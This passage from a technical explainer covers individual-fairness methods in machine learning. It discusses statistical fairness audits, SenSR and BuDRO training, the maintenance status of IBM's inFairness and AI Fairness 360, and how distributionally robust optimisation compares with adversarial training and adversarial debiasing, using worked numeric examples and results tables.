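Audit data are a sample, so an auditor needs to know whether a measured rise in loss could be due to chance. Xue and colleagues' test, FaiTH, puts a confidence interval around the rise. The usual bootstrap, which recalculates a statistic on random redraws of the data, can fail here because the worst case does not always change smoothly with the data. FaiTH uses modified bootstraps instead, one of which draws smaller samples.

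In the COMPAS audit, the tolerance was 3.65 percentage points of extra errors, the midpoint of several estimates of the share of US prisoners who are innocent. Over 50 repetitions, the average rise in errors was 6 points and the average lower confidence limit was 5, so the test rejected the hypothesis that the model was fair. Two methods for reducing group disparities made the result worse, with rises of 15 and 18 points. The one that reweights the training records produced a model with a large weight on race.

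Xue and colleagues also used the test to choose how strongly to simplify a logistic regression. The resulting models had an average rise of 2 points and were the only ones to pass. But the one they describe in detail still used race as a predictor, so a model can pass at a given tolerance while using protected traits.

FaiTH needs only the model's outputs, but it requires a finite set of possible people. Maity and colleagues' test allows continuous features. For a neural network, each person's maximisation problem can have many local maxima, so an auditor usually takes small gradient steps and stops without knowing whether a higher maximum exists. Maity and colleagues therefore define their test by the point that a fixed procedure of this kind reaches. They divide each person's loss at that point by their loss at the starting point, and reject the model if the average ratio is significantly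 above 1.25.

The threshold of 1.25 comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The analogy is loose, since the rule compares selection rates between groups and the test compares losses for the same person. At the 5% significance level, the test subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the average ratio before comparing it with 1.25. If the average is 1.40 and the standard deviation is 1, the adjusted figure with 400 records is 1.32, and the auditor rejects the model. With 100 records it is 1.24, and the model passes.

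Maity and colleagues applied the test to four models that predict income on the Adult data, with ten runs each. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on low earners.

| Model (2021 results) | Balanced accuracy | Adjusted loss ratio | Runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 81.7% | 3.68 | 10 of 10 |
| Sensitive directions removed from the data | 82.5% | 1.66 | 9 of 10 |
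| Reductions, a group fairness method | 80.0% | 5.71 | 10 of 10 |
| SenSR | 76.5% | 1.02 | 0 of 10 |

SenSR passed every time but had the lowest accuracy. The comparison also favours SenSR, because the researchers learned the test's metric by the same procedure as SenSR's, though from different records. The results therefore show that SenSR withstands the kind of attack it was trained against, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform under a metric from another source.

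For large samples, the limit on false alarms holds no matter how many gradient steps the auditor takes. But stopping early can let an unfair model pass, so Maity and colleagues recommend taking as many steps as computing resources allow. They used 500 steps on the Adult dataset. The test needs access to the model's gradients, so it is most suitable for a company's own investigators.

Maity and colleagues also ran simulations with the same metric as the worked audit. With the threshold at 1.25, the test passed models with weights of up to about 1.5 on the sensitive feature. When they rotated the metric's ignored direction by 5 or 10 degrees, the test began to reject models just for having a large weight on the relevant feature.

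### Audits that compare neighbours

A simpler audit compares the model's output for each person with its outputs for their nearest neighbours in the data. It needs no optimisation, but it cannot test a combination of features that nobody in the data has. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) shows that the audit's results can also change while the model stays the same, because small errors in people's features change who counts as a neighbour.

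If each person's recorded position may be off by up to r, the distance between two people may be off by up to 2r. A neighbour may then appear 2r farther away and an outsider 2r closer. A person's set of neighbours is therefore guaranteed to stay the same if the nearest outsider is more than 4r farther away than the farthest neighbour, and no smaller multiple of r would guarantee this. When the set changes, the effect depends on how the audit combines the comparisons. If it averages ten comparisons scored from 0 to 1, replacing one neighbour changes the person's result by at most 0.1.

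In tests with ten neighbours and 30 random perturbations, results were much less stable on COMPAS than on Adult or a bank marketing data set, because neighbours were less clearly separated from outsiders in COMPAS. Using the median comparison instead of the worst one gave steadier results, but a median can hide a single case of very unequal treatment. These tests used straight-line distance, so they do not show how stable an audit with a fair metric would be.

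FaiTH solves a transport problem and uses no nearest neighbours, so the 4r rule does not apply to it, although Binita Maity also counts it among the neighbour-based audits. For losses that vary gradually with distance, Xue and colleagues bound how much a small error in the metric can change FaiTH's result. Their bound is proportional to 1/√ε, so it guarantees little when the radius ε is very small.

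Neighbour comparisons can also continue after a model goes into use. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built a tool that stores every past decision and raises an alarm when a new applicant closely resembles an earlier one but gets a different outcome. It also lists the earlier cases for a person to review. Unlike the transport audit, it can catch a single violation, and it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. An alarm proves that the model breaks the chosen fairness rule, but the tool can miss a violation if the two applicants who would reveal it never both apply.

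## The training loop

An audit searches for the worst nearby population while the model stays the same. During training the model changes thousands of times, and solving the full search again after every change would take too long. Yurochkin and colleagues therefore search on only a few records at a time, and adjust the model and the dual price λ gradually together. Each round of SenSR has four steps:

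1. Draw a batch of records at random from the training data.
2. Move each person xᵢ in the batch to xᵢ*, the x that maximises ℓ(h(x), yᵢ) − λ d(x, xᵢ)².
3. Change λ to max{0, λ − α(ε − m)}, where m is the average of d(xᵢ*, xᵢ)² over the batch and α is a step size.
4. Shift the model's weights a small step, of size β, in the direction that most quickly lowers the average loss on the moved people, who keep their original labels.

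The second step applies the unfair map from the previous section to the current model. The third compares the distance moved, m, with the radius, ε. If the batch moved too far, ε − m is negative, so λ rises and the penalty on distance is larger for the next batch. If the batch left some of the radius unused, λ falls. It can't fall below zero, because a negative λ would reward the adversary for moving people farther.

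In the worked audit, the model's score is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with weights θ₁ = 1 on the sensitive feature and θ₂ = 2 on the relevant one. The only person is at (1, 0) with label 1, the loss is −y times the score, and ε = 0.01. If λ starts at 5, the search in the first round moves the person to (−1, −0.2). The squared distance is 0.04, which is 0.03 more than ε allows, so with α = 100 the update raises λ from 5 to 8. If the model stayed the same, the next two rounds would raise λ to 8.6 and then 8.9, approaching the correct value of 10.

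At the moved point the loss is θ₁ + 0.2θ₂. With β = 0.1, SenSR's model update lowers θ₁, the weight on the sensitive feature, from 1 to 0.9 and θ₂ from 2 to 1.98. Ordinary training on the same record would use the original point, where the loss is −θ₁, and raise θ₁ to 1.1.

### Why the moved point can be treated as fixed

Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, shows that the gradient in the fourth step is the same as if each person's worst point were fixed, so training doesn't have to differentiate through the search. Changing the weights does move the worst point, but at a maximum, a tiny shift in x has almost no effect on the quantity being maximised.

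In the example, with λ = 5, the maximum of the loss minus the transport penalty is 1.2. If θ₂ rises from 2 to 2.1 and the person stays at (−1, −0.2), the value rises to 1.22. Running the search again moves the person to (−1, −0.21) and raises the value to 1.2205, only 0.0005 more. If the change in θ₂ were one tenth as large, this extra gain would be one hundredth as large. The sensitive feature doesn't contribute to the extra gain because it stays at the end of its range.

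The transport penalty doesn't contain the model's weights, so the model update depends only on the loss at the moved point. The update to λ likewise follows from the dual formula in the previous section, whose slope with respect to λ is ε minus the average squared distance moved. This is the bracket in the third step. Both updates are therefore downhill steps on the dual formula, with slopes estimated from one batch.

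The theorem applies to the true maximum. When θ₁ is zero, both ends of the sensitive feature's range are equally bad, so there is no single gradient. With a neural network, the search may also stop at a point that is only locally the worst, a problem SenSR shares with adversarial training.

### What the published code does

The formula has one search over all features, but the code that Yurochkin and colleagues published splits it in two. The first search changes people's features only within the sensitive subspace, where moves add no distance, so λ has no effect. The second search runs only if ε is above zero, and makes small moves in all directions with the penalty λd² applied.

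Splitting the search makes sense because the two kinds of move differ greatly in size. In the worked audit at ε = 0.01, the worst case changes the sensitive feature by 2 and the relevant one by only 0.1. A single search with steps small enough to place the relevant feature accurately would take a long time to cross the sensitive feature's range.

The two main experiments used different radii:

| Task | Radius ε | Step size in the second search | Typical distance the radius allows |
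|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of words | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Income (Adult) | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |

The step size is ε/10 in both cases, and the last column is the square root of ε. The TensorFlow code runs the search with its own built-in version of Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step for each number it adjusts.

The code also draws batches with equal numbers from each class, which isn't part of the formula. Only about a quarter of the people in Adult earn more than $50,000, so a model can reach about 75% accuracy by predicting a low income for everyone. On balanced batches, that prediction is right only half the time. Balancing also centres the transport ball on a population in which half the people are high earners, instead of the population recorded in Adult.

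Yurochkin and colleagues warn that badly chosen step sizes can make training fail, and the structure of the loop suggests how. If the steps in the sensitive subspace are too small, the search hardly moves anyone and SenSR becomes ordinary training. If the steps in the second search are too large, people land far outside the radius, and the model learns from people who differ from the originals in relevant ways but keep the originals' labels. A large α makes λ unstable. In the worked audit, α = 2,000 would raise λ from 5 to 65 in one round. With the model held fixed, λ would drop back to about 5 over the next five rounds and then jump again.

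In the code, the number and size of steps in the first search also limit how far each example can move in the sensitive subspace. The formula has no such limit, because movement in that subspace doesn't count towards ε. If the features are unbounded, a logistic regression with any nonzero weight on a sensitive direction can therefore have an unlimited worst-case loss. Two teams using the same ε but different step settings could train against very different data.

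### Gradient boosting

SenSR's search needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs. A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant has more than five years of experience, and gives the same score to everyone with the same answers. A tiny change in experience usually changes no answer, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. This rules out gradient boosting, a popular method for data in tables that adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

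Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting*, avoid the gradient by letting the adversary move people only to positions that already occur in the training data. A person who moves keeps their own label, so the set of allowed points contains every recorded position with each of the two possible labels. Their method, BuDRO, then finds the worst population by solving a linear program:

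maximise Σ Rᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ, subject to Σ Cᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ ≤ ε and Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = 1/n for every person j.

Here Πᵢⱼ is the share of the population that moves from person j's position to person i's, and it can't be negative. Rᵢⱼ is the loss from comparing the model's score at position i with person j's label, and Cᵢⱼ is the squared fair distance between the two positions. The program uses only the model's scores at the recorded positions, so the model doesn't have to be smooth and can be a decision tree.

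Suppose two applicants differ only in their names. The model gives the first a 90% chance of repaying a loan and the second a 20% chance, and the first repaid while the second did not. The distance between them is zero under the fair metric, so the adversary can swap their positions without restriction. Moving the first applicant to the second's position raises the first's logarithmic loss from 0.11 to 1.61, and the opposite move raises the second's from 0.22 to 2.30, so the adversary makes both moves. The next tree is fitted to data in which the second profile repaid and the first defaulted. It therefore raises the second profile's score and lowers the first's, which narrows the gap.

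Danskin's theorem applies here too, so the worst population can stay fixed while we calculate how the loss on it changes with the model's scores. Fitting each new tree requires only this gradient.

The linear program has n² unknowns, or about 1.3 billion for the roughly 36,000 training records in Adult. Vargo and colleagues use duality to reduce it to a search over one number, then choose each person's destination by comparing the recorded positions directly. Most positions are too far away to consider, so it is enough to compare each person with a list of near neighbours computed before training.

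The restriction weakens the search, because BuDRO, like reweighting, can't test combinations of features that nobody in the data has. Vargo and colleagues prove that the error from the restriction vanishes as the data grow, if the data cover the whole feature space. But their bound shrinks only as n^(−1/(2k)), where n is the number of records and k is the number of dimensions. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many records when k is 3 and about a million times as many when k is 10. They argue that the effective k can be small, because the fair metric confines most of the movement to a few sensitive directions.

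BuDRO was tested on German credit, a data set of 1,000 people labelled as good or bad credit risks, with age as the protected trait. One measure, chosen to avoid judging the method by its own metric, is how often the prediction stays the same when a feature that encodes gender and marital status is changed. The age gap in the table is the largest difference in true positive or true negative rates between age groups.

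| Model (2021 results) | Balanced accuracy | Prediction unchanged | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuDRO | 71.5% | 97.4% | 18.5 points |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 72.3% | 92.0% | 31.0 points |
| Boosted trees, sensitive directions removed | 69.8% | 96.0% | 18.8 points |
| Ordinary neural network | 68.7% | 82.6% | 23.4 points |

BuDRO cut the share of changed predictions from 8.0% to 2.6% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, a small difference for test sets of 200 people, even averaged over ten splits. Removing the sensitive directions from the data achieved nearly as much fairness but lowered accuracy more.

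BuDRO lost more accuracy on the other two data sets: 2.9 points of balanced accuracy on Adult and 2.5 points of ordinary accuracy on COMPAS. On COMPAS, changing a defendant's race or gender never changed BuDRO's prediction. SenSR, applied to a neural network, had the same accuracy of 65.2%, and its predictions stayed the same for 98.8% of changes in race and 97.7% of changes in gender. Restricting the adversary to recorded positions therefore did no visible harm on COMPAS, although that data set has few features and many similar defendants, which favours this kind of search.

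### Available software

IBM's inFairness, a free package for the PyTorch machine-learning library, includes SenSR, SenSeI, and tools for learning a fair metric and auditing a finished model. It doesn't include BuDRO. PyPI's *inFairness* page for the first release, in 2022, listed boosting as "coming soon", but IBM's *Releases* lists only other additions since then, such as fair ranking.

To train with SenSR, a user must supply a neural network, a loss function, a fair metric, the radius ε, the number and size of the search steps, the step size for λ and a multiplier for the loss. None of these has a default. The package can fit a metric to data, but the user must still provide groups of comparable people or records of the protected trait.

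The package doesn't reproduce the original code exactly. In IBM's *Source code for inFairness.fairalgo.sensr*, λ starts at 1 and a single search with one step size replaces the two separate searches, so the settings in the 2019 paper may not carry over. The parameter `lr_lamb` is the step size for updating λ, although the documentation describes it as the λ parameter. The code multiplies the loss by `lr_param`, which the documentation describes as the α parameter. This rescales the model's learning rate with plain gradient descent but has almost no effect with Adam.

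AI Fairness 360, a larger toolkit that IBM started, has a wrapper that lets users train SenSR with the same commands as models in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. According to its documentation, the validation loss, which the wrapper computes on records held out of training, does not include fairness. Developers often stop training when this loss stops improving, but doing so here would select the model with the best ordinary predictions, however unequally it treats comparable people. A user who wants to stop early would have to run a separate fairness audit on the held-out records.

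Neither package has had a recent release. The latest version of inFairness dates from April 2023. According to RepositoryStats' *IBM / inFairness* (2024), its last code change came about a year before September 2024, and 11 reported issues were still open. In 2026, DepScope's *inFairness* still listed the 2023 version and scored its maintenance at 0 out of 25. pepy.tech's *infairness* still counted 2,635 downloads, including automated ones, over 30 days in mid-2026.

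The latest release of AI Fairness 360 in piwheels' *aif360* is from April 2024, and Ecosyste.ms' *aif360* lists support only for Python 3.8 to 3.11. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) found in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* that 53% of open-source fairness projects become inactive within three years. Anyone who adopts SenSR now should expect to maintain their own copy. The licence permits this, and the training loop itself is manageable because it is only a few dozen lines of code.

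## Likenesses to adversarial training, and differences from it

SenSR's training loop has the same shape as adversarial training, but the two methods differ in how they limit the adversary and in which changes they count as movement. Mądry and colleagues write the objective of adversarial training as

minimise over h: the average over all (x, y) of [ the maximum of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) over δ in S ].

Here δ is a change to the input and S is the set of allowed changes. For images, S often contains every change that shifts each pixel by at most 8 levels on a scale of 255. The objective of DRO is

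minimise over h: the maximum over P of [ the average of ℓ(h(x), y) over P ], subject to W(P, Pₙ) ≤ ε.

Adversarial training finds the worst case for each person separately and then averages the losses. DRO finds the worst average loss, with a single limit on how far everyone's data can move in total.

### Limits per person and limits on the average

Suppose there are two people, the radius is 1, and the transport cost equals the distance moved. Adversarial training can move each person by at most 1. DRO limits only the average distance, so it can move one person by 2 and the other not at all. If the cost is the squared distance, as in SenSR, DRO can move one person by at most √2, or about 1.4.

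The shared budget lets the adversary concentrate on the people for whom the model is most sensitive. For example, if moving one person raises their loss by 3 per unit of distance and moving another raises theirs by 1, the adversary can use the budget to move the first.

| Limit on movement | First person moves | Second person moves | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each distance at most 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
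| Average fourth power of distance at most 1 | 1.13 | 0.78 | 2.09 |
| Average squared distance at most 1 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| Average distance at most 1 | 2 | 0 | 3.00 |

Staib and Jegelka proved in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2017) that this pattern is general. They limit the average of the distance raised to a power p. For every p, the worst-case loss under DRO is at least as high as under adversarial training with the same radius, because a plan that moves nobody farther than the radius also keeps the average within the limit. As p grows, long moves count more toward the limit. When p is infinite, the constraint applies to the largest distance instead of the average, and DRO becomes adversarial training.

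Staib and Jegelka checked this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by recording how far the adversary was allowed to move each training image. As p rose from 2 to 7, these distances clustered around the overall radius of 0.1. When they attacked the finished networks with a fixed limit per image, ordinary adversarial training with a multi-step attack gave the lowest error, even though the DRO adversary is stronger. They suggest that their DRO algorithms may not have found the true worst case, or that resisting the shared-budget adversary may leave a DRO model with somewhat higher loss under per-image attacks.

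With a fair metric, limiting the average distance people are moved and limiting each person's distance become identical at radius zero, where both adversaries can move people only along the sensitive directions. The radius used on Adult was so small that SenSR there comes close to adversarial training with perturbations restricted to the sensitive subspace. SenSR therefore differs from ordinary adversarial training much more because of its metric than because it limits the average distance instead of each person's.

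Ehyaei and colleagues connect DRO to an adversarial problem in a different way. They split each of N people into K equal copies, and their adversary moves every copy to a new point and gives it whichever value of the sensitive attribute is worst. The resulting loss never exceeds the DRO loss, and it falls short by at most

(LD + M)/(NK).

L and M limit how fast the loss can grow, since the losses at two points can differ by at most L · dᵖ + M. The constant D doesn't depend on K, so doubling the number of copies halves the bound.

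The copies matter because a DRO adversary can split one person's weight between several points. In the earlier audit of four applicants, suppose again that the moves have transport costs of 0, 0.01, 0.06 and 0.20, and that the total budget is 0.04. In the worst case, the adversary moves two applicants and half of the third applicant's weight, which gives an error rate of 62.5%. An adversary that must move each applicant whole reaches only 50%. The loss is always 0 or 1, so we can take L = 0 and M = 1, and the bound for K = 1 is 25 percentage points. The actual shortfall is 12.5 points, and it disappears with K = 2 because the adversary can then move half of an applicant's weight.

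Ehyaei and colleagues describe this result as an approximation of DRO by adversarial optimisation. But the copies in their problem still share one budget, so the result doesn't show that DRO is close to Mądry and colleagues' objective, where each input has its own limit.

### A fixed price on movement

Both methods need to find inputs that raise the loss as much as possible, and for a neural network this search can have many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and returns the input to S whenever a step leaves it. To test its reliability, they started 100,000 searches from random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different points, but the losses there were very similar. This is good evidence that PGD usually finds something close to the worst case, though a much worse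 point could still exist.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) gives conditions under which the search is provably easy. Its method fixes the penalty λ on movement, so the radius can't be chosen in advance. For each person, the adversary maximises the loss minus λ times the transport cost. SenSR does the same, but adjusts λ during training to keep the average movement near a chosen ε. With a fixed λ, the radius depends on the model. In the worked audit, where the score is x₁ + 2x₂, a λ of 10 gives a radius of 0.01. If training halved the weight on x₂, the same λ would give a radius of only 0.0025, because each unit of movement would raise the loss less.

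A high penalty weight λ makes the search easy if the loss is smooth, meaning that its slope can change only at a limited rate. Suppose the slope of the loss can change by at most 4 per unit moved, and the penalty is λ times half the squared distance, so its slope grows by λ per unit. At λ = 5, the loss minus the penalty has a slope that falls by at least 1 per unit in any direction, so there is a single peak, and an uphill search will find it from any starting point. At λ = 3, the slope can rise as well as fall, and the search may stop at a lower peak.

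Under these conditions, Sinha and colleagues prove that training approaches a point where no small change to the model lowers the robust loss, at the same rate as in comparable results for ordinary training. The proof requires a smooth network, which excludes networks that use the popular ReLU units, because a ReLU's output has a sharp corner. For ReLU networks, they show that finding the worst input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They recommend smooth alternatives such as exponential linear units.

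Their method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training. Most of the extra time goes on the inner search, which they ran for 15 steps per input. SenSR has two searches, and in its published settings the second alone takes 10 steps for the sentiment task and 40 for Adult, so its overhead is probably similar or greater.

On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues set the penalty for altering an image high enough to guarantee that the penalised loss had a single peak for 98% of the training images. All the methods they compared were at least 99% accurate on unaltered images. Theirs matched or outperformed the others against attacks too small for people to notice, but did worse against large attacks. A low penalty permits large alterations, but it also removes the guarantee, so the method becomes a heuristic like ordinary adversarial training.

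### Why free directions break the argument

Sinha and colleagues' argument requires a transport cost that curves upward at some minimum rate in every direction. A fair metric does not meet this requirement, because its cost stays at zero in some directions. In the worked audit, the cost is (x₂ − x₂′)², so changing the sensitive feature x₁ adds no penalty, however heavily the cost is weighted. Searching along x₁ is therefore exactly as hard as maximising the loss itself.

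For example, suppose an applicant has a name score of 0 and a neural network's loss for them is 0.5. If the name score rises, the loss climbs to a peak of 0.8 and then falls. If the name score drops, the loss first dips and then climbs to 1.5. An uphill search that starts at a name score of 0 stops at the peak of 0.8 and misses the worst case. Under ordinary distance, a high enough λ would make the penalty for moving to the higher peak outweigh the increase in loss, leaving only one peak. The fair metric puts no penalty on changes to the name score, so no value of λ removes the second peak. Linear models such as logistic regression don't have this problem, because their loss only rises or only falls along any direction, and the worst case is at one end of the feature's range.

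Sinha and colleagues allow some features to have an infinite cost, so that an adversary can change only a small region of an image. This removes the other features from the search. A fair metric needs the reverse, which is free movement in some directions, and the search then has no penalty to guide it in those directions.

Giving the sensitive feature a tiny weight restores the assumption, but the λ needed to guarantee a single peak then keeps the adversary from moving that feature far. With a transport cost of 0.001(x₁ − x₁′)², the slope of the penalty along x₁ grows by only 0.002λ for each unit moved. If the slope of the loss can change by 4 per unit, λ has to exceed 2,000. At that value, an adversary facing a loss with a slope of 1 along x₁ would move the feature by only 0.25, although its full range is 2. A smaller weight doesn't help, because λ has to rise in proportion. The guarantee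 therefore holds only when the adversary makes modest moves in every direction, and replacing one name with another is usually a large move.

For neural networks, SenSR therefore relies, like ordinary adversarial training, on experience that gradient searches tend to find points with high enough loss. Mądry and colleagues gathered their evidence on small pixel changes, and it may not apply to long moves through a sensitive subspace.

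### Testing the fair metric on word sentiment

The 2019 sentiment experiment in which Yurochkin and colleagues compared an expert's list with learned directions also separates the effect of robust training from that of the fair metric. They represented each word, such as "smart" or "anxiety", by a GloVe vector, a word embedding of 300 numbers derived from the words that tend to appear near it. They then trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to classify the words. Such a classifier could summarise customer reviews or news articles, which often contain people's names. A name should not affect the result, so the fair metric puts all names at distance zero from each other.

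They tested the finished classifiers on 94 names, 49 typical of Caucasian and 45 of African-American people in the United States. The race gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores, and the gender gap compares 48 female names with 46 male names. The cuisine gap compares the earlier pair of sentences about Italian and Mexican food, to test whether fairness extends beyond names. A score is the logarithm of the odds the classifier gives to "positive" over "negative", so a gap of 7 means that typical odds for one group are about 1,100 times those for the other.

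The comparison included DRO with Euclidean distance, Sinha and colleagues' approach. It also included two methods that alter the word vectors before ordinary training. One projects out the sensitive directions that SenSR uses, and the other is an earlier technique for removing gender bias from word vectors. Each figure is an average over 10 runs, with 90% of the words used for training and 10% for testing.

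| Method (2019 results) | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Earlier debiasing of word vectors | 94% | 6.85 | 4.33 | 3.44 |
| DRO with ordinary distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Sensitive directions projected out | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, directions learned from baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
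| SenSR, expert's list of names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

With ordinary training, the classifier tended to rate Caucasian names as positive and rated the median African-American name as negative. DRO with an ordinary distance cut the race gap by 45%, so general robustness helps even when nobody specifies which differences are unfair. But the remaining gap of 3.88 still means typical odds differ by a factor of nearly 50. At the same accuracy, SenSR cut the gap by 96%, which reduces that factor to about 1.35.

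Ordinary distance works poorly here because different names can be far apart in the word vectors. A ball large enough to reach from one group's names to the other's may also reach from positive words to negative ones, and training against it would blur the distinction the classifier is supposed to learn. The fair metric lets the adversary move far between names but only a short way in other directions. However, the figure of 3.88 depends on the radius, and a different radius would give a different compromise between the gap and accuracy.

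Much of SenSR's advantage comes from identifying the sensitive directions, since projecting them out reduced the race gap to 1.00 without an adversary. Robust training accounts for the further fall to 0.30. It made a larger difference on the other two measures, where projection did worse than DRO with ordinary distance. One likely reason is that names also differ slightly outside the 50 learned directions. Projection leaves those differences for the network to use, whereas SenSR's adversary can exploit them within its radius.

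The version that used the expert's list overfitted to the names on it, which were also the test names. Only 32 of the baby names used to learn the directions were in the test, so the low gaps with learned directions are better evidence that the method works on new names. The cuisine test, however, has just one pair of sentences.

### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing has a similar name to adversarial training but solves a different problem. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models together. The predictor estimates an outcome, such as a person's income bracket, and the adversary predicts a protected trait, such as gender, from the predictor's output. Training rewards the predictor for accuracy and penalises it when the adversary predicts well. If even a good adversary can do no better than chance, the output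 carries little information about gender.

The adversary in adversarial debiasing is a trained model that guesses the protected trait and never alters anyone's features, whereas the adversary in SenSR is a search for altered features. Adversarial debiasing doesn't need a fair metric, but it does need the protected trait for the records it trains on. SenSR needs the trait at most for learning the metric.

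The two methods also enforce different kinds of fairness. According to *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of the field, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell applied their method to demographic parity (also called statistical parity), equality of odds and equality of opportunity, all of which compare groups. Equality of odds requires the groups to have equal rates of favourable predictions among people with the same true outcome, and equality of opportunity requires this only among people whose true outcome is favourable. The adversary receives only the prediction for demographic parity, but it also needs the true outcome for equality of odds, since the groups may differ in how often that outcome occurs.

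As with other group criteria, a model can satisfy these and still treat similar people very differently. When Yurochkin and colleagues tried adversarial debiasing on the Adult dataset, it narrowed the gaps between groups but did worse on individual fairness than ordinary training.

### Ordinary adversarial training and gaps between classes

Ordinary adversarial training has no fairness goal, but it can still change how a model's errors are distributed. Most research on this concerns image classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), Xu, Liu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class, and compared each class's error rate with and without adversarial training.

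| Class | Error on unaltered images, ordinary training | Error on unaltered images, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary network misclassified every attacked image in all four classes, so adversarial training made the network more robust on each class. But cats gained the least robustness and lost the most accuracy on unaltered images, where the accuracy gap between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. Xu and colleagues found similar patterns with another architecture, another data set and other robust training methods.

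They explain the effect with a model of two classes, one of which is more spread out and therefore harder to classify. In one example, a single feature has an average of −2 in the easy class and 2 in the hard class, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best boundary for ordinary training is at −0.34, and it misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class. An adversary that can move each example by 0.5 effectively shifts the averages to −1.5 and 1.5, which moves the best boundary to −0.08. On unaltered examples, this new boundary misclassifies 2.8% of the easy class and 14.9% of the hard class. The average error hardly changes, but the gap between the classes grows from 7 to 12 percentage points.

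*GF-Score* (2026) cites findings that accuracy under attack can differ by more than 30 points between classes, and it lists methods for reducing these gaps. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several of the methods, most of which give difficult classes more weight in the loss or change how far the adversary may move their examples. Xu and colleagues' proof assumes two classes with different spreads, and in their model the ordinary error rates are equal when the spreads are equal. *FERD* (2025) therefore makes too strong a general claim when it calls the gaps an inevitable result of making models more robust.

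Classes are distinct from protected groups. In lending, the classes are people who repaid and people who defaulted, and both include men and women. A gap in error rates between classes can still create a gap between groups if the groups contain different proportions of each class. In the Adult dataset, 31% of men and 11% of women earn at least $50,000. If a model were wrong about 15% of high earners and 3% of low earners, regardless of gender, it would be wrong about 6.7% of men and 4.3% of women.

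### Ordinary adversarial training and protected groups

Evidence on protected groups is more limited. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained logistic regression and a small neural network on Adult, three times each, with and without adversarial training. The attack could change six numerical features, including age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They measured the gap between groups as the percentage of men whom the model predicts to be high earners minus the percentage of women.

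| Model | Gap, unaltered data | Gap under attack | Balanced accuracy, unaltered data | Balanced accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 19.0 points | 23.9 points | 76.5% | 64.1% |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 18.5 points | 19.2 points | 74.0% | 71.9% |
| Neural network, ordinary | 18.6 points | 24.2 points | 78.3% | 62.8% |
| Neural network, adversarial | 18.3 points | 18.9 points | 77.5% | 74.2% |

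In Rivas and Frank's experiments, attacks widened the gap between men and women, and adversarial training removed 86% of that increase for logistic regression and 90% for the network. It barely changed the gap on unaltered data. Reducing that gap by about half required adding an explicit limit on it to the training objective.

The design of the attack helps explain why. It could not change categorical features such as occupation, race or whether someone was recorded as a husband or a wife, and the models did not receive sex as an input. The attack therefore never changed a husband to a wife, as SenSR's adversary can. Training against small changes in age and working hours does little to reduce a model's reliance on features that stand in for gender.

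Other measures are less reassuring. Rivas and Frank's logistic regression recognised a different share of actual high earners among men than among women, and the gap between those shares rose from 12.2 to 17.3 points on unaltered data. With three runs and standard deviations above 4 points, the rise could be due to chance, and for the network it was less than 1 point. Rivas and Frank also cite a 2021 study by Sooksatra and Rivas, in which adversarial training increased unfairness on Adult by a measure based on equality of odds. A model can keep the same overall gap in favourable predictions while its errors shift between groups, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

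Ehyaei and colleagues compared the individual fairness of ordinary adversarial training and DRO under their causal metric. They measured the share of people for whom someone within a small causal distance would get a different decision. This share was lower with causal DRO than with adversarial training on Adult, COMPAS and a synthetic data set, across 100 random seeds. Similarly, in the sentiment experiment, robustness under ordinary distance reduced the race and gender gaps between names, but by less than SenSR did with the fair metric.

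## Penalties on unequal outputs

SenSR and adversarial training train a model on altered inputs that keep their original labels. Penalty methods such as SenSeI instead compute the ordinary loss L(h) on the original records and add a term ρR(h) that grows when comparable people get different outputs.

### SenSeI's penalty

To compute SenSeI's penalty, an adversary pairs each recorded person x with a counterpart x′, who need not be in the data. Yurochkin and Sun define R(h) as the largest average difference in output that any such pairing can produce:

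maximise the average of D(h(x), h(x′)), subject to the average of d(x, x′) being at most ε.

The counterparts form a population within transport distance ε of the data, so the adversary searches the same kind of ball as in SenSR. It maximises the gap between two outputs of the model instead of the loss against a label.

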